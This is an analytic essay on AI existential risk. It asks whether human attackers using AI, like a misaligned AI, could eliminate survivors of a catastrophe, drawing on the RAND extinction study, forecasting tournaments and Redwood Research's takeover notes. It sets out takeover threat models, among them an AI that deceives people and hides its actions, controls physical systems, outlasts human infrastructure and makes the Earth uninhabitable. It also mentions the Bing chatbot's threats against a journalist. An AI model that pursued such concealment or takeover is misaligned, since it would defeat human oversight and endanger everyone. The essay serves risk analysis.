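# Whether human attackers using AI could wipe out survivors as a misaligned AI might

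## The survivor argument and why it matters for misuse

Researchers on existential risk study events that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects, such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). They often rank AI above war and disease, partly because they think advanced AI could easily go wrong and partly because they expect that nobody could start again after a takeover by a hostile AI. On this view, some people would survive a nuclear war or a plague and could rebuild, but after a takeover the AI would still be there and still be acting.

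This claim, here called the survivor asymmetry, is about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims nobody intended. But people can also use AI to attack other people, and a few might want to kill on the same scale. It is much less obvious whether their attacks would also wipe out the survivors.

### The argument in steps

In its plain form the argument runs as follows:

1. Nuclear war and pandemics, even very bad ones, would leave some people alive.
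2. Those survivors may recover, since a small population can persist and, given enough time, rebuild.
3. A misaligned AI that had defeated humanity would go on acting against the survivors, or would remake the world in ways they could not live through.
4. So an AI catastrophe is more often final than a war or a pandemic that kills as many people at the outset.

The conclusion is about what happens after a catastrophe, not how likely one is. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and the founder of AMI Labs, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone could accept that and still think AI is the graver danger, if an AI catastrophe would leave almost no survivors.

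### What the terms cover

People who quote odds of AI "doom" mean different things by it. Some mean that every human dies, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The survivor argument needs finer distinctions than these.

*Extinction* means that no human being remains alive. *Existential catastrophe* is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, such as a takeover that left most people alive but permanently denied all of them any say over the future. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of the field, traces this usage to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats such a takeover as a real possibility and the exact death toll as secondary.

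A global catastrophe is existential if humanity never recovers from it. Recovery requires that the survivors last and eventually rebuild. The Black Death killed roughly a fifth of the people then alive over a few decades, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about forecasting, and humanity recovered.

The remaining two terms concern whose aims an AI system serves. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a bad actor who uses a language model to get the knowledge for a biological attack. *Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Ord's example is the chatbot that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine in 2023, which produced threats of revenge against a journalist who had written a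 critical story. This is a mild case, since Ord adds that the chatbot was simulating a vengeful character, not really trying to take revenge. Still, Microsoft did not intend the threats, whereas in misuse the AI does what its user asks.

### How many survivors are enough

The claim that a nuclear war would leave survivors is fairly well supported. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one model in which more than five billion people die after a war between Russia and the United States, mainly because smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. That model still leaves a couple of billion people alive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports a rival model with less soot and milder effects. Ord knew of no scientific pathway from all-out war to extinction with the arsenals of 2024, though he expected those arsenals to grow.

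Natural pandemics also seem likely to leave survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible route from a natural pandemic alone to human extinction. The epidemics that European colonists carried to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, among the worst losses on record, but some people survived. Researchers are much less sure about engineered pathogens, and their judgements of the risk range from "extremely low" to a few per cent this century. These pathogens are the weakest point in the claim that war and disease leave survivors, and Ord expects language models to increase the number of people who could attack with them.

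Whether survivors could then recover depends heavily on how many there are. In an essay funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez considered how likely each of three cases was to end in extinction within about a generation. She describes the result as a first step and leaves aside the chance that survivors live on but never rebuild.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage assumed | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
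|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

She is optimistic for several reasons. Survivors of a collapse would have leftover food and goods to live on while they learned to farm and fish. Humans survived for thousands of years without modern technology, in nearly every climate. And survivors would live in many separate groups, so a drought or an outbreak that killed one group would usually miss the others.

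Extinction is much less likely if survivors live in many separate groups. If there are N groups, each with a chance q of dying out, and what happens to one has no bearing on the rest, the chance that all of them die out is q^N. With eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, and a very pessimistic q of 99%, the chance of extinction is only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it rises to 45%, but Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group of that size would fail 99 times in 100.

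She acknowledges that the argument's weak spot is its assumption that the groups' fates are independent. Weather and local disease roughly satisfy this assumption, but an attacker who goes from one group to the next and learns on the way does not satisfy it at all, so scattered survivors are safe mainly as long as nobody is looking for them. Even if the groups' fates stay independent and the attacker only makes each group's position worse, the result changes drastically. If q rises from 99% to 99.99%, the probability that the same 800 groups all die out is about 92%.

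There is no agreed figure for the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. She thinks a smaller population would make extinction more likely but not certain, and notes that the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. In the 2025 Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, gives a higher figure of a few thousand. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, far more than either minimum.

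The best-known definition of human extinction in forecasting comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The organisers asked specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, about global disasters up to 2100. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. A forecast of "extinction" in this tournament therefore allows for some survivors.

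According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Based on these figures, the experts seem to expect about three in ten catastrophes to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in nine. These ratios are crude because they divide one median by another, but both groups plainly thought that most global catastrophes would leave more than 5,000 people alive. The groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

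The tournament's 5,000-person threshold makes forecasts easier to score, but it fits the survivor argument loosely. The tournament would not count a world with 8,000 survivors as extinct, although Rodriguez would expect them to die out more often than not. It would count a world with 4,000 as extinct, although Vermeer's figure implies that they might revive the species. A low forecast of extinction therefore leaves out worlds like the first, where the survivors may still die out later.

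### Whether a human attacker could qualify

Many of the tournament's participants applied the survivor argument to AI as well. They said that killing nearly everyone is extremely hard, and that an AI would have little reason to bother with people in remote places who posed no threat to it. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, on the introductory AI risk site AISafety.info, replies that an explosion has a limited radius and some people are immune to a disease, whereas an AI in control of the world's industry could keep expanding until the planet no longer supported human life. Survivors would die from the side effects even if nothing hunted them. A reader's comment on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI already in control would be in no hurry.

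So the step about survivors contains two mechanisms. The AI could pursue survivors, continuing to act against them and adapting to what they do, or it could transform the world for its own purposes and kill them as a side effect. The transformation requires something close to control of the planet. Pursuit requires persistence, the ability to adapt and enough capability to reach people who are hiding, but none of these requires the aims behind the pursuit to be a machine's.

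Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks, hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes. Success would have left the world's population close to the tournament's threshold of 5,000, but the cult came nowhere near having the means. If the survivor argument depends on the attacker being adaptive and capable, it might also apply to a group with Aum's intentions and a sufficiently capable AI, whether the AI gives advice, carries out steps under orders or takes over the goal altogether.

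There are reasons to doubt that human attackers using AI could wipe out survivors as a misaligned AI might. A human attacker would need food, power and accomplices while the attack was destroying the society that provides them. Police, armies or a disaffected follower could stop him, and he may lose interest once he has what he wants. Most attackers would also want somebody to survive, if only themselves. AI might make the initial attack far worse without making it easier to hunt down the last communities. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that full extinction would require follow-up action after society has started to collapse. A human attacker's dependence on society would matter most at that stage.

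Whether attackers using AI could wipe out survivors matters when researchers divide existential risk among its causes. Ord, for instance, puts the risk over the next hundred years at one in ten from unaligned AI, one in thirty from pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. Each estimate combines the chance that a catastrophe happens with the chance that humanity never recovers from it. An AI-assisted plague could be counted under either pandemics or AI. An estimator who counts it as a pandemic will tend to assume that survivors are as likely to recover as they would be from any other pandemic, which is too optimistic if the attacker can keep coming after them. An estimator who counts it under AI may assume that recovery is as unlikely as after an AI takeover, which is too pessimistic if AI only makes the first attack easier. In that case, misuse should raise the estimated number of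 catastrophes but leave the share that are permanent roughly unchanged.

The answer also affects where funding should go. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, so it offers little protection against a user who intends to kill. If human attackers using AI could leave no survivors, as a misaligned AI might, then limiting access to the most capable systems and catching attackers early deserve some of the priority that alignment now gets for that reason. If they could not, refuges and food stocks would do more good against human attackers than against a misaligned AI, since nobody would come looking for the people inside.

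## What a misaligned AI is said to do to survivors

People in a well-stocked shelter could wait out a nuclear war. A hostile AI might pursue them, or it might ignore them and use the land, air and water around them for its own purposes. Hiding well helps against pursuit, but it does little for people whose surroundings can no longer support life.

### Losing the habitat

A compact version of the habitat argument appears in *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* It starts from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, which already controls the world and faces no opposition. From there it runs as follows:

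1. The AI has some goal, and more energy, materials and computing power would help it reach almost any goal. It therefore expands its industry.
2. That industry grows exponentially and doubles in size much faster than human economies do.
3. Nothing stops the growth until the AI begins to run short of matter and energy in the solar system.
4. Long before then, the Earth stops being a place where people can live. The AI might capture all of the sun's energy, cover the ground with power plants and data centres whose waste heat scorches it, or take the planet apart for raw materials.
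5. The remaining people die, although the AI never set out to kill them.

The argument for the fourth step is that people can live in only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter, so an AI that gave human life no value would be very unlikely to settle on one of them by chance.

Exponential growth would also give survivors little warning. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's installations cover 1% of the world's land and double in area every year. After three years they would cover 8%, and a remote village might have noticed nothing. They would cover all of the land before the end of the seventh year.

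The same process would remove the protection that comes from living in many separate groups. Rodriguez's 800 groups were very unlikely to all die out, even with a 99% chance of failure each, because each group faced its own dangers. If a single cause decides what happens to all of them, the chance that they all die is 99%, however many groups there are.

The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI with a whole solar system to use would still have a reason to use the Earth's surface, because living things are fuel. It estimates that burning the living matter on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy that sunlight brings to it in a day, and the AI could use the extra energy to do everything else sooner. The essay gives this figure from memory, years after its author worked it out. If the figure is right, the gain equals only about ten days of sunshine,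 but that would be reason enough for an AI that placed no value at all on human life.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that an AI could cause a catastrophe without hostility, consciousness or any explicit intention to do harm. But they think predicting extinction requires a stronger argument, because people live in many places and circumstances and some might adapt. The argument has to explain why attempts to intervene would fail, why nobody would survive and adapt, and why nobody would recover, and evidence for one of these steps does not support the others. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly says that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children, and outpace humanity's ability to understand the threat and respond.

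By these standards the habitat argument is strong on whether people could survive but weak on whether anyone could intervene. If an AI rebuilt the planet for its own purposes, it is hard to see how anyone could adapt. But the argument assumes that every attempt to stop the AI has already failed. AISafety.info acknowledges this and lists the ways in which people might live: nobody builds a superintelligence, its makers succeed in aligning or controlling it, somebody stops it partway through a takeover, or it ends up caring a little about people. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely can accept the whole argument and remain fairly unworried.

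### Time after a takeover

Some participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament stressed how hard it would be to kill some eight billion people by 2100. An AI that already held power would face no such deadline. Critics of RAND's Vermeer-led work on AI and extinction argue that taking control requires far less killing than extinction does, and that an AI in control could then bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. They cite the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 people who came under occupation.

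So an AI could defeat humanity first and exterminate the survivors later, using methods too slow or too visible to work against a functioning army. A few thousand people in hiding are a serious problem for an attacker who has to finish before somebody stops him, but an AI in control could resume the search a century later. This assumes that the AI keeps both its control and its aims until the killing is finished.

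*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on an eight-week debate in 2023 between 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The two groups disagreed partly about whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

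When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, the figures were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Part of the disagreement is therefore about when the harm would come. But the broader set included extinction through misuse, a halving of the population and very low well-being, so the sceptics' 30% does not mean they expect a misaligned AI to kill the survivors eventually.

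### The RAND study

The habitat and no-deadline arguments both describe a world in which the AI has won. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, instead asks whether an AI could kill everyone using threats that people already fear. Its hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Societal collapse did not count as extinction, however severe.

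They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet. Vermeer's account, together with the passages of the report in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), gives these results:

| Threat | Why some people would survive | What might kill the rest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to target everyone or irradiate all farmland, and would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs | Nothing that the team could identify | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
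| Pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves | Follow-up action against isolated groups | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but the team could not rule it out |
| Geoengineering | Under ordinary global warming, people could move as far as the poles | Much more potent greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

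The pathogen scenario shows why isolated communities matter. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, but a disease kills only the people it infects. If one person in 10,000 avoided infection, 800,000 people would survive however deadly the disease was. To reduce that number to 4,000, an attacker would have to infect all but one person in two million. Beyond a certain point, a deadlier disease kills almost no one else, and the outcome depends on whether the attacker can find people who are deliberately avoiding all contact.

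Geoengineering would destroy the survivors' habitat, so an AI would not need to search for them or take over the world first. Once released, the gases would keep heating the planet even if the attacker were gone. The AI's main difficulty would be organising the production of a few hundred million tonnes of gas without international monitors noticing in time. RAND's team considered this scenario a potential refutation of their hypothesis, and it is the one in which isolation protects survivors least.

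The researchers also thought that a capable attacker might use a second method against the places where people had survived the first. Even without a second attack, a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. They thought the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to form a viable population, although they acknowledged that pockets of people might hold out and start again.

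Critics objected that a very capable AI need not limit itself to the three methods a research team studied. This is fair, so failing to find a route to extinction is only weak evidence that none exists. But it is difficult to give much weight to methods that nobody can describe.

From their scenarios the team derived four conditions for extinction and concluded that an AI would have to meet all of them:

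1. It has the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It controls the key physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and can hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It can carry on without people to support it.

The fourth condition is a serious obstacle for today's AI, which runs in data centres that need electricity and maintenance. RAND's researchers expected this infrastructure to shut down once enough people had died, so an AI that attacked too early might disable itself while isolated communities were still alive. Capable robots could remove this obstacle and would also help with the second condition. In a separate RAND paper on robotics, researchers raise the possibility that a single software update could let a hostile AI act physically through millions of widely used robots, although they expect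 the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without intending to. He notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous.

The first condition and the habitat argument, in which people die although nobody aims to kill them, seem to conflict, but both can be true because they apply at different times. While people can still resist, an attack that leaves survivors probably won't lead to extinction unless the attacker is determined to kill them too, and RAND's team found that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. Once people can no longer resist, the attacker's indifference to them is enough to cause extinction.

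### Whether an AI would bother with remote groups

Forecasters in the tournament doubted that an AI would have any reason to kill the last survivors. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples, who do not depend on the rest of civilisation. The tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than five thousand people survived. Another team thought an AI would be no more likely to exterminate villagers in remote parts of Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons, since neither could threaten it.

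The habitat argument is the better reply to this. An AI that ignores the villagers won't pursue them, but they will still die if its industry makes the planet uninhabitable. The worried participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues instead compared the arrival of AI to the arrival of humans, which often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents. The two comparisons mostly restate the disagreement. Raccoons do well among people because they can live in the places that people build, but it is far from clear that people could live in the places that an AI would build.

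A second reply is that survivors might be a threat because they could build another superintelligence to compete with the first. According to *But why would the AI kill us?*, killing people sounds easier than watching all of them closely enough to prevent this, and the essayist asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" That seems reasonable for survivors who have engineers and computers. It is much less convincing for a fishing village, which could not build an AI for generations. An AI with no deadline could leave the village alone until the villagers tried to build one. One commenter who shares the essayist's general worry is also less confident, and thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to cause billions of deaths but puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%.

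AISafety.info accepts that remote groups might pose no threat so long as they did not begin to rebuild. An AI that left such groups alone but destroyed any that started to industrialise would permanently prevent humanity from recovering, even though the species would survive.

### Whether an AI would care slightly

An AI might also spare people because its aims gave some weight to their survival, which is what writers on the subject usually mean when they say it "cares". Very little weight might be enough. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. It might acquire this motivation in training, or other powerful parties that cared about people, such as aliens it met later, might reward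 it for sparing humans.

Redwood's calculation starts from an 85% chance that the AI would have at least this slight motivation and a 20% chance that slight motivation would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so people would be safe from industrial expansion in roughly 70% of takeovers. Slight motivation would not be enough if the AI were too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or if several AIs were racing one another and none could slow down without falling behind. An AI might also never get round to something it cared about so little.

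Redwood puts the chance that a takeover leads to human extinction within 300 years at about 25%. Industrial expansion, which would destroy human habitat, accounts for 15 percentage points of this. Killing during the takeover, or afterwards to keep power, accounts for about five, and AIs that actively want people dead account for about four. Redwood describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the exact percentages deserve little trust.

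The result is very sensitive to the first number. A reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Their main reason was that giving an AI real concern for actual people would require alignment work to go very well, and in that case there would probably have been no takeover. With the reader's figure in place of 85%, people would be safe from industrial expansion in only about 8 to 12% of takeovers. Both the 85% and the reader's figure are guesses, because no superintelligence yet exists to study.

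Even if Redwood's figure is right, an AI's slight concern for people would protect them from only some dangers. It would be unlikely to stop the AI from killing large numbers of people if that made its takeover more likely to succeed. The AI might also leave survivors in a shelter on a ruined planet, since preserving the Earth would take more resources than preserving its inhabitants.

The AI would keep its power in the 75% of takeovers that people survived. The survivors could live for as long as the AI allowed, but they could not regain control of their future. Many such worlds would not meet Rosenberg and colleagues' definition of an existential catastrophe, which required extinction or a population or economy that stayed tiny for a million years. All of them would meet Bostrom's wider definition. The survivor asymmetry is therefore better supported if it means that humanity could not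 recover than if it means that nobody would survive. To cause an equally final catastrophe, an attacker without lasting control of the world would have to kill everyone, or leave too few people or too poor a habitat for recovery.

### Six properties of an attacker who leaves no survivors

RAND's four conditions concern an attack on a world that can still fight back. The no-deadline argument adds a fifth property, freedom from effective opposition, and the habitat argument adds a sixth, the power to make the Earth uninhabitable. Together, these six properties form the extinction profile, which leads people to say that a threat would leave no survivors.

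An attacker does not need all six properties. Hunting down the last communities requires all but the destruction of the habitat. An AI that had already taken over could kill everyone through industrial expansion without intending to, and by then without hiding anything. The kind of geoengineering RAND studied would require intent and a great deal of concealment, but much less ability to keep operating afterwards, because the gases persist on their own.

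A human attacker who uses AI might have any of the same properties:

1. A total aim: the attacker intends that nobody should survive, and does not stop at victory, revenge or the deaths of a particular group.
2. Physical means: the attacker controls machines, factories or weapons that can affect people wherever they live.
3. Help and concealment: the attacker can get the human help that the plan requires, and can keep everyone else from discovering it in time.
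4. Carrying on unattended: the attack can continue after the society that supplied its power, parts and labour has collapsed.
5. Freedom from effective opposition: nobody is left who can stop the attacker, so the attack has no deadline.
6. Habitat destruction: the attacker can make the Earth unable to support human life, so that even people whom nobody finds will die.

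## Three roles AI can play in a human attack

The number of these properties a human attacker could get from AI depends on how much of the attack he leaves to it. An attacker who only asks it questions must still make every decision and carry out every step, but if he gives it his goal and leaves the rest to it, the attack might continue after he dies.

### Adviser, directed operator and delegate

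An *adviser* helps a human attacker design and plan the attack but takes no action itself. A *directed operator* carries out steps of the attack while a human continues to direct it. A *delegate* receives the attacker's goal and pursues it without further human direction.

| Role | Who holds the goal | Who chooses the next step | If the human dies or stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The human | The human, who may take the AI's suggestion | The AI contributes nothing more |
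| Directed operator | The human | The human, though the AI settles the details of each order | The AI finishes its current order and waits |
| Delegate | The human at first, then the AI as well | The AI | The AI carries on for as long as it has power and working machines |

"The human" may be a group, and then the attack loses its human only when nobody is left who can direct it.

The last column matters most to survivors. An epidemic or a greenhouse gas may outlast the attacker, but pursuit needs somebody, or something, to notice where the survivors went and decide what to do next. When the AI is an adviser or a directed operator, the human attacker does this, so the pursuit ends when the attacker dies.

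Whether an AI is a directed operator or a delegate depends on the order it receives. A good test is how much the AI would still have to decide if it never heard from the human again. "Cut the power to this town" leaves nothing to decide once the power is off. But "Make sure this town never recovers" could take decades of work, so an AI given that order would effectively be a delegate.

Nick Bostrom divided AI systems in a similar way earlier. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's blog notes on Bostrom's book of that name, quotes his definitions of a *genie*, which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a *sovereign*, which has an open-ended mandate to pursue long-range objectives. He also describes an *oracle*, which only answers questions. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter containing these definitions, includes his warning that people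 might misuse an oracle that works as intended. Bostrom was classifying designs, whereas the roles here describe what an AI does in a particular attack, so the same system could fill all three.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, has a finer scale with five levels, each named after the user's role. (Confusingly, its "operator" is the human.) According to the summary in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the user directs every action at the lowest level and plans and acts jointly with the agent at the second. At the third, the agent leads but consults the user, and at the fourth it asks for approval only in specified risky situations. At the fifth, the user can only watch.

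A directed operator corresponds to the lowest two levels and a delegate to the highest. The levels between are harder to classify, because the agent chooses the steps but the human can still refuse. If an agent needed occasional approval and its owner died, the agent would stop at the first step that required his consent, which might come the next day or never. For survivors, such an agent is a delegate if it can reach the goal without him.

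### A human who supplies the planning

In most accounts of how an AI might take over the world, the AI does its own planning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith names three properties that would together make an AI dangerous in this way. The first is advanced capability, which means that the AI outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering and persuasion. The second is that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, a reasonably accurate understanding of what it would gain from power over people.

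An essayist replying to Carlsmith on an online forum agrees that the combination is dangerous but denies that all three properties have to belong to the AI. A person could supply the planning and the awareness. The essayist makes the point by altering the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into paperclips, people included. The altered version runs as follows:

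1. An AI is extremely good at carrying out tasks, but it cannot plan strategically or understand its own situation.
2. A person can do both, and wants power.
3. The person writes the plans, steps in whenever the work calls for strategic judgement, shields the AI from detection and runs it on a growing scale.
4. The person and the AI now have all of Carlsmith's properties between them, and the danger comes from the combination, wherever its parts are.
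5. So the outcome can be as bad as in the original story. Everyone permanently loses power or dies, except perhaps the person in charge.

The AI in this version is a directed operator, and the goal is no longer paperclips but the person's own power.

Few would dispute that some people plan well and want power, but it is less certain that a highly capable AI unable to plan will be around for long. The essayist thought such an AI might arrive well before one that can plan, because language models were already doing impressive work without clear signs of strategic planning. The gap between the two now looks narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists agents with high levels of cyber autonomy among the subjects of recent research. The thought experiment still works if the AI can plan but its owner doesn't let it. However, there is less reason to expect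 the human-led catastrophe to come first, and that expectation is the essayist's main argument for giving it priority.

The essayist's precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. People spent years planning and gathering intelligence, and the code only carried out their decisions. Stuxnet shows that this division of labour can work against a target the planners have studied closely. It is weaker evidence about an attack on everybody, because the planners would have to study every target.

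The step to permanent loss or extinction is the weakest in the argument. Someone who wants power usually wants people to have power over. The essayist argues that the abilities needed to subdue everyone would also be enough to kill them, but this shows only that the person could kill everyone, not that he would. The essayist answers the objection that humanity might recover by saying that permanent rule by one person would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. That is right by Bostrom's definition, but one person's rule can't outlast his life. The AI in the story cannot plan, so it could not govern after him. He would need a successor or a different AI that could act as his delegate.

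### Whether the pair is simply one agent

Someone could object that the altered story changes very little, because a person and an AI that have all three properties between them are one dangerous agent, which Carlsmith's account already covers. The essayist replies that such a pair differs from an autonomous AI in how easily it can be prevented, detected and scaled up. Police, treaties and limits on access already restrain people, whereas preventing dangerous aims from emerging inside an AI requires new technical work. A person and an AI also have to communicate and move resources, which outsiders may notice. And one person can direct only so many systems, a limit that autonomous systems don't have.

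This is a good answer to the objection, but all three differences make the human-led attack easier to stop or smaller in scale, and so less like an attack by a misaligned AI. The essayist is unsure which would be worse in the long run, since an autonomous AI could operate for longer and adapt without guidance.

The limit on how many AI systems one person can direct most directly affects pursuit. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the idea of a manager's span of control, and treats the number of agents an expert can reliably oversee as an open research question. That number depends on the goal, the field and how much accuracy matters compared with cost.

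In Rodriguez's example, the survivors are in 800 separate groups. Suppose, purely for illustration, that acting against one group takes a month and that one person can direct ten such operations at once. An attacker working alone would need 80 months, or nearly seven years, during which the survivors could move or learn to resist. With nineteen equally capable accomplices he would need four months, but any of them might lose heart or betray him. An AI delegate with enough machines could run all 800 operations at once.

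Attackers can spread their attention more thinly than careful managers can. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that one person can use a car as a weapon today and might use a fleet of cars in future. Mistakes would also matter little to an attacker until near the end of a massacre. An attacker could fail many times and still kill most people, but killing everyone would leave room for almost no failures.

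The attacker might also stop paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers come to trust automated output too much and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge it. An attacker in this state directs the AI in name only, because the AI picks the next step and his judgement no longer slows it down much. But if the system still waits for his approval, it will stop when he dies, even if he had been approving requests carelessly.

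So the essayist concedes in the reply that people directing AI would pursue survivors less widely than an autonomous AI could, as long as they really direct it. This concession doesn't cover AI acting as a delegate, but the AI in the essayist's story could not be a delegate.

The essayist also considers whether this is just the familiar worry about powerful technology in the wrong hands, and replies that nuclear weapons and pathogens have narrow uses, whereas AI could help with almost anything, keeps improving and costs almost nothing to copy. The low cost of copying matters most for survivors, because arresting one attacker would not prevent another from using the same AI.

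### The border with misalignment

A person who hands an attack over to a delegate gives up control on purpose, which makes the attack hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from loss of control, which it classes as a malfunction. A delegate that somebody releases in order to kill would fit both categories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recognises that people could lose control of AI deliberately, by releasing systems that act with great independence.

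Google DeepMind's researchers sort risks by who has the bad intent, because stopping a malicious person takes different measures from stopping a malicious AI. Misuse is when a user intentionally causes harm against the developer's wishes, and misalignment is when the AI knowingly causes such harm. The researchers put deliberate loss of control mostly under misuse because they expect the defences to resemble those against terrorists. Some cases could count as both, such as a misaligned AI recruiting a malicious person to help it steal a copy of itself.

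In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin instead asks whether human decisions are the main cause of a catastrophe. He excludes cases in which an AI clearly and directly works against its operators' decisions.

A stricter scheme comes from Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They define omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans, and ask whether an intent to kill lay behind it and, if so, whose. This gives five categories, each with an invented story:

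1. Unintentional omnicide: nobody has the goal of killing people. Machines gradually take over work and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve.
2. Omnicide by states: countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and border incidents escalate into a world war.
3. Omnicide by institutions: a robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens and hopes to use its vaccine as a bargaining chip.
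4. Omnicide by individuals: small groups who want everyone dead rehearse in simulated worlds until their plan works.
5. Omnicide by AI: AI systems intend the killing, and no human intends omnicide.

A case that fits more than one category goes in the first one it fits. Since AI comes last, an omnicide that began with a human intent to kill counts as human, even if an AI planned it and did all the killing. An attack meant to kill only part of the population also counts as intentional omnicide if nearly everyone dies. Critch and Tsimerman borrow this rule from the legal idea of transferred intent, under which a murder that causes a mass killing as collateral damage makes the whole event murder.

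The scheme is useful for assigning responsibility, but it was not meant to measure the survivors' prospects. It does not separate killing everyone from killing almost everyone, and the survivor argument depends on that difference. The catastrophe in the habitat argument is also hard to classify. An AI whose industry ruined the Earth without any intent to kill would seem to belong under unintentional omnicide, next to pollution and lost farmland. Yet Critch and Tsimerman's story of omnicide by AI ends with AI systems harvesting people as building material and fuel. The kind of catastrophe that best supports the survivor asymmetry could therefore go in either category.

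### Four cases on the border

Suppose that a man orders a capable AI to kill everyone, and it does. Under the first-match rule, this counts as omnicide by an individual, and most people would call it misuse. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) observes that misuse presupposes a kind of alignment, because the AI has to do what its malicious user wants.

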